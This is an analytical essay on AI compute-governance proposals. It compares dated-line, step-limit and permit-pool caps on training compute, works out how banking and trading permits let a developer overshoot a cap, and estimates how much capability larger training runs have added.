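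Nardo modelled the target on the Paris climate agreement, in which governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C. They could accept that number while disagreeing about how to meet it, and Nardo wanted a number for AI that would work the same way. Nardo therefore proposed no means of enforcement and no official justification, but did argue that faster growth would bring little benefit because an economy takes five to ten years to adjust to something like ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already suggested, without giving a number, that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows.

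One commenter objected that climate targets don't include a fixed temperature rise per decade. A 2°C target amounts to a fixed budget of carbon dioxide, whereas Nardo's proposal sets no total and only limits how large a model can be at each date.

### The formula and its dates

In year $Y$, the training compute $F$ of every model must satisfy

$$\log_{10} F < 24 + 0.2\,(Y - 2022).$$

The limit starts at $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2022, roughly the size of the largest runs at that time, according to Nardo's reading of Epoch AI's data. It doubles every 18 months and rises a hundredfold each decade. The 2026 limit is $10^{24.8}$, or about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

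Developers passed that level long ago. The largest known training run is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is 79 times the 2026 limit. Solving the formula for the year gives

$$Y = 2022 + \frac{\log_{10}(5 \times 10^{26}) - 24}{0.2} \approx 2035.5,$$

so the line reaches Grok 4 in the middle of 2035. Nardo also gives a table with one limit for each calendar year, and on that version developers would have to wait until 2036. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for Grok 4 rest largely on vague statements from xAI, but an error of a factor of two would move the date by only a year and a half.

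Actual growth is much faster than the line allows. In 2023, Nardo put it at 0.5 OOM a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 0.7 OOM a year since 2020, or fivefold. One year of growth at that pace equals three and a half years of growth along the line.

These dates are based on raw operation counts, but Nardo prefers a stricter measure, the "effective training footprint," which also counts gains from better algorithms. If a new method lets developers reach the same test scores with half the operations, each operation counts double. Suppose algorithms became twice as efficient every year. Even with the limit growing 58 percent a year, the permitted number of actual operations would be multiplied by $1.58/2 = 0.79$, so developers would have to make their largest runs about a fifth smaller each year. Somebody would also have to measure algorithmic progress every year, which is much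 harder than counting operations.

### Three ways to write a growth cap

Nardo's formula is a dated line, which limits every model by date alone. Legislators could instead set a step limit, which caps each new model at a fixed multiple of an earlier one, or give each developer a yearly compute pool. All three can produce the same growth if every developer trains one model a year at the largest size allowed, but they give different results when a developer waits.

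Suppose a developer trains a model at the 2026 limit, trains nothing from 2027 through 2029, and resumes in 2030. The step limit is 58 percent, and each year's pool equals that year's limit under the growth line.

| Rule | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of its 2026 model | Multiple of the 2030 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated line | $4.0 \times 10^{25}$ | 6.3 | 1 |
| Step limit from its own largest model | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.6 | 0.25 |
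| Step limit from anyone's largest model, if a rival has kept pace with the line | $4.0 \times 10^{25}$ | 6.3 | 1 |
| Pool, unused allowance lapses | $4.0 \times 10^{25}$ | 6.3 | 1 |
| Pool with banking | $9.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 14 | 2.3 |

If the line depends only on the date, skipping three years earns a developer nothing extra, but the developer can still go from $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ to $4.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in one step because the line rose in the meantime. Whether the frontier also jumps depends on other developers. If a rival has trained at the line every year, the frontier stood at $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2029 and rises by the usual 58 percent. If all developers waited, it rises more than sixfold at once. No model crosses the line in either case, so the rule fully controls harm that depends on the peak, but it does nothing to prevent sudden jumps.

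A step limit does control suddenness, but legislators have to settle several details that the dated line avoids, including a minimum interval between steps. Without one, a developer could train ten models in a year, each 58 percent bigger than the last, and finish at a hundred times its starting point. The permitted step also has to stay the same however long it has been since the last model. A rule that allowed 0.2 OOM for each year elapsed would let the developer in the example take 0.8 OOM in a single step, as under the dated line.

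A growth limit must also specify which earlier model it is measured from. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. If the limit were based on a developer's most recent model, OpenAI would have lowered its own future limit by training a smaller one, and developers would learn to avoid small models. Measuring from the developer's largest model so far avoids this problem.

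It is harder to decide whose largest model should be the baseline. If each developer's baseline is its own largest model, the rule favours whoever is ahead. A newcomer whose best model used $10^{23}$ FLOP would need nine years to reach the 2026 line, and might find it quicker to buy a company with a bigger model. If the baseline is the largest model in the world, the newcomer can catch up in one step without moving the frontier by more than 58 percent. But regulators would then need to know about unannounced models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points out that its data lag behind actual training and leave out undisclosed models. A public database isn't enough, so developers would have to register their runs.

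Saving can put a run above the line only under a compute pool. With banking, the developer adds three unused allowances to its 2030 allowance and trains a model with more than twice the compute the dated line permits. How far above the line it can go depends on how long it waits and how fast the allowance grows.

Even if unused allowance lapses, a developer can carry compute forward by saving a model and training it further later. It can train one model with its whole 2027 allowance, then continue training the same model in each of the next three years. By the end of 2030 that model has had $9.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of training, the same as with banking, and the developer has never exceeded a yearly allowance. People can test the intermediate versions, so capability rises more gradually than with banking, but the model ends equally far above the line. Another drawback for the developer is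 that the model keeps its 2027 design. Nardo's footprint prevents this workaround because it counts all the operations since training began and adds the footprint of any model that the developer builds on. A pool needs the same rule for each model.

Developers use a lot of compute on experiments as well as on final training runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. A pool that covers both experiments and final runs must therefore be larger than the biggest run regulators want to allow. A developer could then cut back on experiments for a year and do a final run above the line without having saved any allowance. Fewer experiments would probably make its model worse, which limits the temptation. Combining the pool with a dated line for single runs would remove that temptation.

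### Hardware piling up beneath a slow line

Several commenters on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* worried that if the limit rises more slowly than the supply of computing power, hardware will go unused and the gap between what developers may train and what they could train will keep growing. One commenter thought the limit should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Otherwise, somebody could rush ahead and build something much better than the best legal model. Another pointed out that the proposed limit, which doubles every 18 months, already rises slightly faster than Moore's law, and the first commenter accepted this.

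That answer compares the line with the wrong quantity. The gap depends on how much computing power the world has, which grows with spending as well as with better chips. Epoch AI finds that AI chips give 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, or 0.17 OOM, which is a little below the line. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by 0.40 OOM a year. If sales keep growing at that rate and the line rises at 0.2, the ratio of sales to the line grows by 58 percent a year and a hundredfold in a decade. A training limit might reduce the demand for chips, but probably not by much, because most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues.

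The gap is already very large. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train Grok 4. At the same efficiency, a run at Nardo's 2026 limit would need 1/79 of that, or about 3.1 million chip-hours. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, so it could complete such a run in about two hours, or in nine days using 1% of its capacity. Even the $9.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP run from the pool example would take the whole site only about 30 hours.

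So hardware would not slow a developer with saved allowance, and would do little to slow a cheat. Under a dated line, unlike a pool with banking, no developer can lawfully use this overhang, so the remaining danger is evasion or repeal. One person in the thread replied that stopping cheats from exploiting spare hardware may be easier than making AI safe on a very short timescale. That may be right, but a regulator would have to watch every cluster of about 15,000 chips, and a commenter doubted that anyone could police training spread across many sites.

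Another suggestion was to slow growth from its current rate while gradually closing the gap. This would require a limit that rises faster than Nardo's. At 0.40 OOM a year, the limit would keep pace with chip sales and the gap would stop widening, but the limit would rise by a factor of 2.5 each year instead of 1.58.

### Starting below the frontier

GPT-4 already exceeded the limit when Nardo proposed it. Nardo assumed that GPT-4 took $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, an amount the formula wouldn't allow until March 2029, and accepted that the target would halt larger models until then. Epoch AI has since estimated GPT-4 at $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which would be allowed from August 2028. Epoch AI also lists 33 publicly disclosed models of at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, all above the 2026 limit.

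The limit must apply only to training new models, since the post describes a future period of several years in which the economy absorbs GPT-4. Nardo's wording is broader, stating that there "cannot exist an ML model" above the limit in a given year. But if existing models stay in use, the line doesn't describe the frontier until it catches up with them. Starting it at $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2022 would now mean about nine years with no model larger than Grok 4, followed by slow growth.

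A commenter argued that the limit should start from the present frontier, because developers without a GPT-4 of their own would otherwise have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo answered that starting from the frontier on the day of negotiation would reward stalling. When the frontier grows by 0.7 OOM a year and the line by 0.2, each year of delay raises every later limit by 0.5 OOM, or a factor of about three. Nardo therefore fixed the start at 1 January 2022.

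Nardo's other defence was that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked even though it let some countries keep their weapons. The commenter replied that those countries, unlike OpenAI, could back the treaty with threats. Nardo's start date removes the reward for stalling, but it would require the leading developers to give up far more than a line starting today would. A government that wanted their consent would probably have to start the line higher. Restarting it at Grok 4's level in 2026 would make every later limit 79 times larger.

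### Capping scores instead of compute

Another commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* suggested that regulators limit results, by taking a basket of benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) and allowing the best average score to rise by no more than a set percentage a year. This would cover gains from better algorithms and fine-tuning, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* illustrates the problem with counting operations, reporting that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* also proposes limiting results, with the major developers agreeing to a maximum yearly growth in frontier capability.

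One such basket now exists, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Regulators could draw a line on that scale that rises by, say, 7 points a year.

The main difficulty is that a developer can calculate a run's operations in advance but learns the score only once the model exists, so a cap on scores could stop a release but not the training. Developers would also have a reason to do badly on the tests. The commenter thought they would have no incentive to cheat, because journals would refuse to publish scores above the limit, but a company can keep a model for its own use without publishing anything. The commenter later noted that developers could also move into fields the basket didn't cover, and suggested testing large language models in each new field to set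 a low starting score there. A reply proposed a compromise in which regulators limit compute directly and use the basket to adjust the limit as algorithms improve. Developers could then still check their compliance before a run, and Nardo's footprint would gain the yearly measurement it lacks.

Developers could not bank allowances under a cap on scores. Operations add up across runs and years, so a developer can save some for later, but two models that each score 70 don't add up to one that scores 140. Regulators could write such a cap as a dated line or a step limit, but not as a pool.

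## Tradable compute permits: how large a jump saved allowance can fund

A company could fund a capability jump with saved permits only if permits were required for training and could be carried forward. Two proposals from 2026 each meet one of these conditions. Christoph would require permits for large training runs but does not mention saving them. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save permits, but would require them only for inference.

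### The two proposals

In Christoph's scheme, a regulator uses compute thresholds and related signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then caps the total compute available for those runs in each period. Developers need permits for these runs, which are counted in units of compute and can be bought and sold. Independent evaluations help set a multiplier for each developer, so that those with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse need fewer permits per unit of compute and those with weak safeguards need more. At a multiplier of 0.8, the same permits cover 25 percent more training than at a multiplier of 1. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

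Tradable compute permits are modeled on the EU carbon market, which began with too many permits and a price crash. Regulators then tightened the cap, and Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who studies compute permits, reports that covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47 percent. Christoph's article doesn't specify how long a period lasts, whether the cap grows or whether permits expire, and the author's World Economic Forum profile lists no fuller account of the scheme. Legislators would have to settle these points themselves, and the carbon market they would be copying lets firms save permits.

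Bornstein and Bedi count allowances in units of electrical power, such as one megawatt. Each year a governing body would give them free to every company above a set level of computing. Company $i$ receives

$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i,$$

where $O_i$ is the number of operations it uses, $B$ is a benchmark for the power an operation needs, and $C_i$ is an assistance factor that the governing body sets. A company that beats the benchmark has allowances left over to sell or bank. Bornstein and Bedi leave training out because they fear that a cap on all AI computing would harm research.

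They also model how a company would respond. Running $x$ operations leaves it with a loss of $1/x^k$ from imperfect performance, where $k$ measures how quickly more computing reduces the loss, and costs it $a$ per operation. Without a scheme it does best at

$$x = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{1/(k+1)}.$$

If allowances trade at a price $b$, every operation uses up an allowance the company could have sold, so the cost per operation rises to $a+b$ and the company runs fewer operations. With $k = 1$ and $a = b = 0.01$, its usage falls from 10 units to about 7.1. Bornstein and Bedi's model covers a single year, so it leaves out banking.

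### Deriving the jump

Now put the banking rule on Christoph's target. Let a developer's training allowance be $g^t$ in year $t$, so that it is 1 in year 0 and grows by a factor of $g$ each year. The developer trains a model with its whole allowance in year 0, saves in years 1 and 2, and in year 3 spends everything it has on one run. Compared with its last model, the new one uses

$$g + g^2 + g^3$$

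times as much compute. Compared with what year 3's allowance would cover alone, it uses

$$\frac{g + g^2 + g^3}{g^3} = 1 + \frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{g^2}$$

times as much. Dividing the logarithm of this second number by the logarithm of $g$ gives the number of years by which the run is ahead of schedule, meaning how much longer the developer would have had to wait for a single year's allowance to cover it. If the developer keeps saving for ever, the excess over the current allowance approaches $g/(g-1)$, which the last column gives.

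| Growth factor $g$ | Run compared with its last one | Step possible without banking ($g^3$) | Run compared with year 3's allowance | Years ahead of schedule | Excess with endless saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 2.74 | 10.6 | 11 |
| 1.585 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 2.03 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 1.75 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 84 | 64 | 1.31 | 0.2 | 1.33 |

The second row uses Nardo's rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The figures are lower than in the earlier comparison of growth caps because the developer in that comparison saved for three years instead of two.

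Under the loosest cap, the developer's new model uses 84 times the compute of its last one, but a factor of 64 comes from growth that the rule allowed anyway. Measured in orders of magnitude, banking accounts for 6 percent of the increase. Under the tightest cap, which limits growth to 10 percent a year, the new model uses only 3.6 times the compute of the last one, but banking accounts for 78 percent of the increase. A regulator who sets that cap wants frontier training compute to take a decade to grow by a factor of 2.6. A developer can exceed that growth in three years by saving its allowance for the first two and spending it all in the third.

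The tighter the growth cap, the more banking undoes it. If the allowance grew fivefold a year, as frontier training compute has done since 2020, saving for two years would put a developer only about seven weeks ahead. Banking would hardly matter under a cap that matched today's pace, but such a cap would be unnecessary.

When the allowance doubles every year, all the earlier allowances together come to slightly less than the current one, so even a developer that has saved since the start can at most double its run. When the allowance grows slowly, past allowances are nearly as large as the current one, and the savings keep adding up. If the allowance stays constant ($g = 1$), the excess equals the number of years' allowance in the run and has no limit. A legislator would create this case by adopting Christoph's cap, holding it constant and letting permits last indefinitely. Carbon caps usually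 shrink, and a shrinking compute cap would allow an even larger jump. If the allowance fell by a tenth each year, three years' worth would fund a run 3.3 times the third year's allowance.

The frontier may move less than the developer does, because rivals keep training. Suppose one of them spends its whole allowance every year, so that the frontier stands at $g^2$ after year 2. The saver's model then exceeds it by a factor of

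$$g + 1 + \frac{1}{g},$$

which is never less than 3. For $g = 1.1$ it is 3.0, when the cap's designers meant the frontier to grow by a factor of 1.1 that year. Competition therefore doesn't prevent the jump under a slow cap, though it does shorten the jump under a fast one, from 84 to 5.25 for $g = 4$.

A developer can reach these multiples without stopping its research. If it uses nine-tenths of each year's allowance on experiments and saves only the part meant for the final run, every ratio in the table stays the same. It must, however, use all the savings in one run. The multiples also leave out better algorithms, which let a saved operation accomplish more the longer the developer keeps it.

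### Whether saving would pay

Power companies never rushed to spend their saved nitrogen oxide allowances, and AI developers might not rush either. We can check this roughly with Bornstein and Bedi's loss function. Suppose $k = 1$ and a company gets 10 units of inference allowance a year. If it uses 10 units in each of two years, its losses add up to $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. If it uses 5 and then 15, they add up to about 0.27. A company that benefits from compute only in the year it uses it therefore does best to use the same amount each year, and has no reason to save.

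Training is different because the model lasts. A developer that already has a 10-unit model gains nothing, on this measure, from training another of the same size. It does better to wait a year and train a 20-unit model.

With a growing allowance, waiting has a cost, because the developer goes without a better model in the meantime. Start again from a model of size 1. Training every year gives losses of $1/g$ and then $1/g^2$. Saving the first year's allowance gives a loss of 1, since the old model stays in use, and then $1/(g+g^2)$. Saving comes out ahead when

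$$1 + \frac{1}{g + g^2} < \frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{g^2},$$

which simplifies to $g^3 < g + 1$, or $g$ below about 1.32. If each extra operation adds less, so that $k$ is close to zero, the threshold rises to about 1.62. Developers would therefore be most tempted to save under slow growth caps, exactly where saving lets them overshoot most.

This is a rough guide, because Bornstein and Bedi designed the function for inference and the comparison covers only two years and one developer. It also ignores the customers a developer loses to rivals with newer models and the practice it misses by not training, both of which make saving less attractive. However, a developer can use its chips for other work while it saves training allowance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs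 among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also reports in the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. If other developers are in the same position, a company could sell more inference for two years while saving its training permits.

An oversupply of permits would make saving even easier. If a regulator issued more permits than developers wanted at first, as happened with emissions permits in Europe, developers could bank the spares without giving up any training.

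### Whether the chips would be there

A developer needs enough chips to spend three years' allowance in one run. Suppose the scheme started at the size of Grok 4, which took about 246 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours, and the allowance doubled each year. The run in year 3 would be 14 times as large and need about 3.4 billion chip-hours at the same efficiency. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, split roughly evenly between inference and research and development. The research and development half could finish the run in about 165 days. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-4.5 lasted between 90 and 165 days, so the chips in use before the scheme began would have been enough.

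At $g = 4$ the run would need 84 times Grok 4's chip-hours, or about 21 billion. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, could complete it in under eight months. Epoch AI also finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years, so a developer could order one when it began saving and have it ready when it wanted to use the saved allowance.

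Run length is a tighter constraint. Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and will reach the nine-month limit around 2027 if the trend continues, according to Epoch AI. Until then, a developer could use some of its saved allowance by running the same chips for longer. If its usual run takes three months and its fleet grows with its allowance, a run of 2.74 times the allowance takes a little over eight months. Once ordinary runs last nine months, the developer would need 2.74 times as many chips for a run that size.

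A developer with saved allowance could probably find the chips to use it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity, so they can expand without building data centers if cloud companies have room. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, now rents some of its own capacity to Anthropic and Google. Developers also have chips they could reassign. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Reassigning chips can be difficult, though. Anthropic warns in its filing that leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit the company poorly if its needs change, and chips arranged to answer customers' questions may be poorly suited to training a single huge model.

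The excess is greatest under slow caps. Training runs are also smallest under those caps, so chip shortages would do the least there to stop developers from using saved allowance.

### Concentrating compute without saving any

Developers can also get this kind of jump by buying allowances, without waiting to save them. If the allowance doubles each year, even a developer that saves indefinitely can at most double the size of the run it could train on the current year's allowance alone. Buying the allowance of one equal rival doubles the run immediately. Purchases therefore pose a greater risk than savings when the cap grows quickly.

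The increases from saving and trading also multiply. If five developers each save for two years and four of them sell everything to the fifth, the fifth's run is 8.75 times one developer's allowance for that year at $g = 2$ and 13.7 times at $g = 1.1$.

Real developers use different amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. If a regulator gave out allowances in those proportions, OpenAI could multiply its largest run by 3.5 by buying all the others' allowances, and SpaceXAI could multiply its own by 10. These factors are approximate because Epoch AI's ranges for some of these companies are wide.

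Rivals might refuse to sell, because a developer without an allowance can't train anything that year. But a developer that had fallen behind, or mainly wanted to serve its existing models, might sell at a high enough price. An auction would let a developer buy permits without finding a rival willing to sell. Christoph wants to auction permits, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes permits to build computing hardware and robots that would also go to the highest bidder. Christoph says one advantage of trading is that it sends scarce compute to its highest-value uses. This is the usual argument for permit markets, and it holds for carbon, because it doesn't matter which chimney emits a tonne. But the highest-value use of training compute may be one enormous run, and trading would then help one developer gather the permits for it.

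Limits on how many permits a company may hold would make this harder, but two developers could still train a model together, each using its own permits, without either exceeding its limit.

A developer can also concentrate the compute it already has on a single training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6 and 12.3 percent over periods of about a year, using documents from the companies' stock market listings. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

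If a regulator set each developer's pool at what it now spends on research and development, a developer could put its whole pool into final runs in a single year, without saving or buying permits. This would multiply the compute in those runs by about 10 for OpenAI, 8 for Z.ai and more than 4 for MiniMax. OpenAI could increase its largest run by an even larger factor, because the 9.6 percent of its pool that now goes to final runs is spread over several models.

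Denain and Wu point out that these are shares of spending, and that chips usually do fewer operations per dollar in experiments than in a final run. If experiments get half as many operations per dollar, final runs account for about 17.5 percent of OpenAI's operations, and the factor falls from 10 to 5.7. Even a developer that moved only a fifth of its operations from experiments to final runs would more than double the compute in its final runs.

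Christoph's scheme largely avoids this problem because its permits apply only to high-stakes runs, so most experiments wouldn't need them. But a developer could keep practising on runs just below the threshold while saving its permits for a big one. Christoph worries about developers splitting up their work to stay under the threshold, but not about the large run they might be saving permits for.

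### Rules that would shrink the jump

A regulator could limit banking without banning it by making permits expire after one extra year, but this does little when the allowance grows slowly, which is when limits are most needed. With this rule, the largest run is $1 + 1/g$ times the current allowance, where $g$ is the allowance's annual growth factor. That is 1.5 times the allowance at $g = 2$ and 1.91 times at $g = 1.1$, which still puts the developer 6.8 years ahead of schedule.

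Limiting how much each developer can save works better. EPA's Good Neighbor Plan would have limited the region's banked allowances to 21 percent of the season's emissions budgets. The same limit on each AI developer's own account would keep any run to 1.21 times the year's allowance. A run of that size would come two years ahead of schedule if the allowance grows 10 percent a year, and about three months ahead if it doubles each year ($g = 2$).

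Bornstein and Bedi's way of handing out allowances would discourage saving as a side effect. Their formula gives a company more if it uses more operations, and they cite the EU's practice of basing free permits on a two-year average of output. Suppose a regulator based training allowances on average use over the previous two years, and a developer's allowance would otherwise stay at 1 unit a year. If the developer trained nothing in years 1 and 2, it would receive 1 unit in year 1, half a unit in year 2 and nothing in year 3, so it could save 1.5 units instead of 3. However, developers would have a reason to use as much compute as they could each year to protect their next allocation, even though the cap is meant to limit growth.

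How much computation a saved allowance covers also depends on its unit. Bornstein and Bedi's allowances are for power, so a saved one covers more operations once chips become more efficient. Christoph's permits are for compute, so a saved one covers the same number of operations regardless of chip efficiency.

Christoph's multiplier could do the most to limit jumps if the regulator based it partly on the size of the run. Suppose a run twice the year's allowance needed two permits for each unit of compute, a run three times the allowance needed three, and so on. A run $x$ times the allowance would use up $x^2$ years' worth of permits. A developer with 2.74 times its current allowance could then train a model only 1.65 times the normal size (the square root of 2.74), and would get half as many years ahead. The multiplier Christoph describes depends on evaluations of safeguards and misuse risk.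 If a developer had trained nothing for two years, the latest model available to evaluate would be far smaller than the one it planned to build.

Only a limit on the permits that anyone may use for a single model closes all these routes, because it applies whether the permits came from savings, rivals or cancelled experiments. In effect it adds Nardo's dated line to the permit market. Developers could still save and trade permits, and could use saved permits to train more models in a busy year, as long as no model went above the line.

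## What larger training runs have bought in capability

If the allowance grows by 58 percent a year, a developer that saves for two years can train a model with about eight times the compute of its last one. This should concern a regulator only if the larger run produces a much better model. So far capability has risen far more slowly than compute, and one of the largest recent gains came from a model trained with less compute than its predecessor.

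### Capability rises with the logarithm of compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. One benchmark can't do this for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$:

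$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent, and $\alpha$ sets how steep it is. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta used the same algorithms and data and varied the compute $F$. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

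$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The term $b$ measures how good the algorithms and data are. The average value of $k$ was 0.168, so each doubling of compute adds about 0.12 units, whether the developer goes from $10^{24}$ to $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP or from $10^{26}$ to $2 \times 10^{26}$.

A training run with eight times the compute adds $0.168 \times \ln 8 \approx 0.35$ units, close to the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97). The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, so this gain equals about eight months of ordinary progress. The values of $k$ for the three families range from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the gain at five to nine months.

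### What eight times the compute does to task length

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by time horizon: the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that time horizon $Y$ depends only on effective compute, the training compute $F$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$. They also assume that $A$ improves through experiments, which use compute as well. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and under these assumptions that can only happen if

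$$Y \propto (A F)^{\gamma}$$

for some constant $\gamma$. If the growth of all research and training compute halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, they forecast models with a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

Whitfill and his co-authors had 30 data points for their test of $\gamma$ on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, mostly time horizons inferred from benchmark scores, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups, and 95 percent after they adjusted for the larger models having too little training data for their size. The slope is about 0.454, so an eightfold run multiplies the time horizon by

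$$8^{0.454} \approx 2.6.$$

Ho and colleagues' work gives a second estimate. They found that $Y = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$, where $Y$ is the time horizon and $C$ is capability, fits METR's measurements well. By this formula, an extra 0.35 units of capability would multiply the time horizon by 3.6, with a range of 2.5 to 4.6. A developer whose last model could handle five-hour tasks would get one that handles tasks of about 13 to 18 hours.

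Most of that gain comes from growth in the allowance, not from saving. Saving only doubles the third year's run, which under these two relations makes the longest task a model can manage about 40 to 55 percent longer.

Even this may overstate the gains, because returns seem to fall at the largest scales. Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the compute used for each is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took nearly nine times the compute and raised the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, from 115.4 to 125.5, according to Epoch AI. Going from 70 to 405 billion took nearly six times the compute and added only 3.5 points, compared with about 8 if the earlier rate had held. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and the shortage of training text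 probably explains some of the flattening. Whitfill and his co-authors count the flattening as weak evidence of diminishing returns, and their own data fit slightly better if $\gamma$ falls as compute grows.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The Llama comparisons hold the training method fixed, which developers don't do. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, according to the blogger tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 units above GPT-4, and a tenfold increase in compute should by itself add about 0.39. tmychow also drew a trend line through Meta's Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on or above it. So the extra compute improved capability by about as much as one would expect.

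GPT-4.5 set a record on Epoch's index only among models that don't reason before answering. It scored 137.6, below the 142.7 that OpenAI's own o1 had scored two months earlier. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 150.0, a record for any model. It gained 0.56 units over GPT-4.5 in a little over five months, even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it.

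Epoch AI's explanation is post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers refine the model. Until 2024 most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024 they found that reinforcement learning could teach models to reason. The model attempts problems such as mathematics questions or programming tasks, a checker marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The model learns to work through a problem at length before answering, so it also uses more compute per answer. With this method, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI says a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping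 post-training at $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training data to do this, while Anthropic was beating it at coding.

The jump from GPT-4o to o1 is a clearer example, though Epoch AI is only guessing that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on a set of hard math problems. In a joint post with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI judges that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

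Larger training runs explain little of the progress in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Most of the leading models from that period, including OpenAI's o3, were trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute. Tripling the compute should add about 0.18 units on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and o3 was 0.91 units above GPT-4. Extra compute in the final run therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of o3's gain.

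### Why operation counts now predict less

Training operations aren't all equal, as o1 shows, but a regulator that adds them up treats them as if they were. The count also leaves out some sources of capability. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute. Developers also use models to write training data and to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and regulators often count neither. After training, a model can do more if it has tools such as a web browser, or more time to think. For tasks that a model can solve at all, more thinking time often costs less than more reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*.

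A permit scheme could count some of this, for instance by adding the compute used to train a small model's teacher to the small model's own total. It could hardly count thinking time, which users buy after training.

Large runs still matter. The compute used for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months. Starting from a hundredth of a run's total compute, it can grow that fast only until it makes up most of the total. After that, tripling post-training compute means nearly tripling the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that this point was about a year away and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. If so, developers could advance without bigger runs only temporarily, and saved allowance is worth more now than it would have been in 2025.

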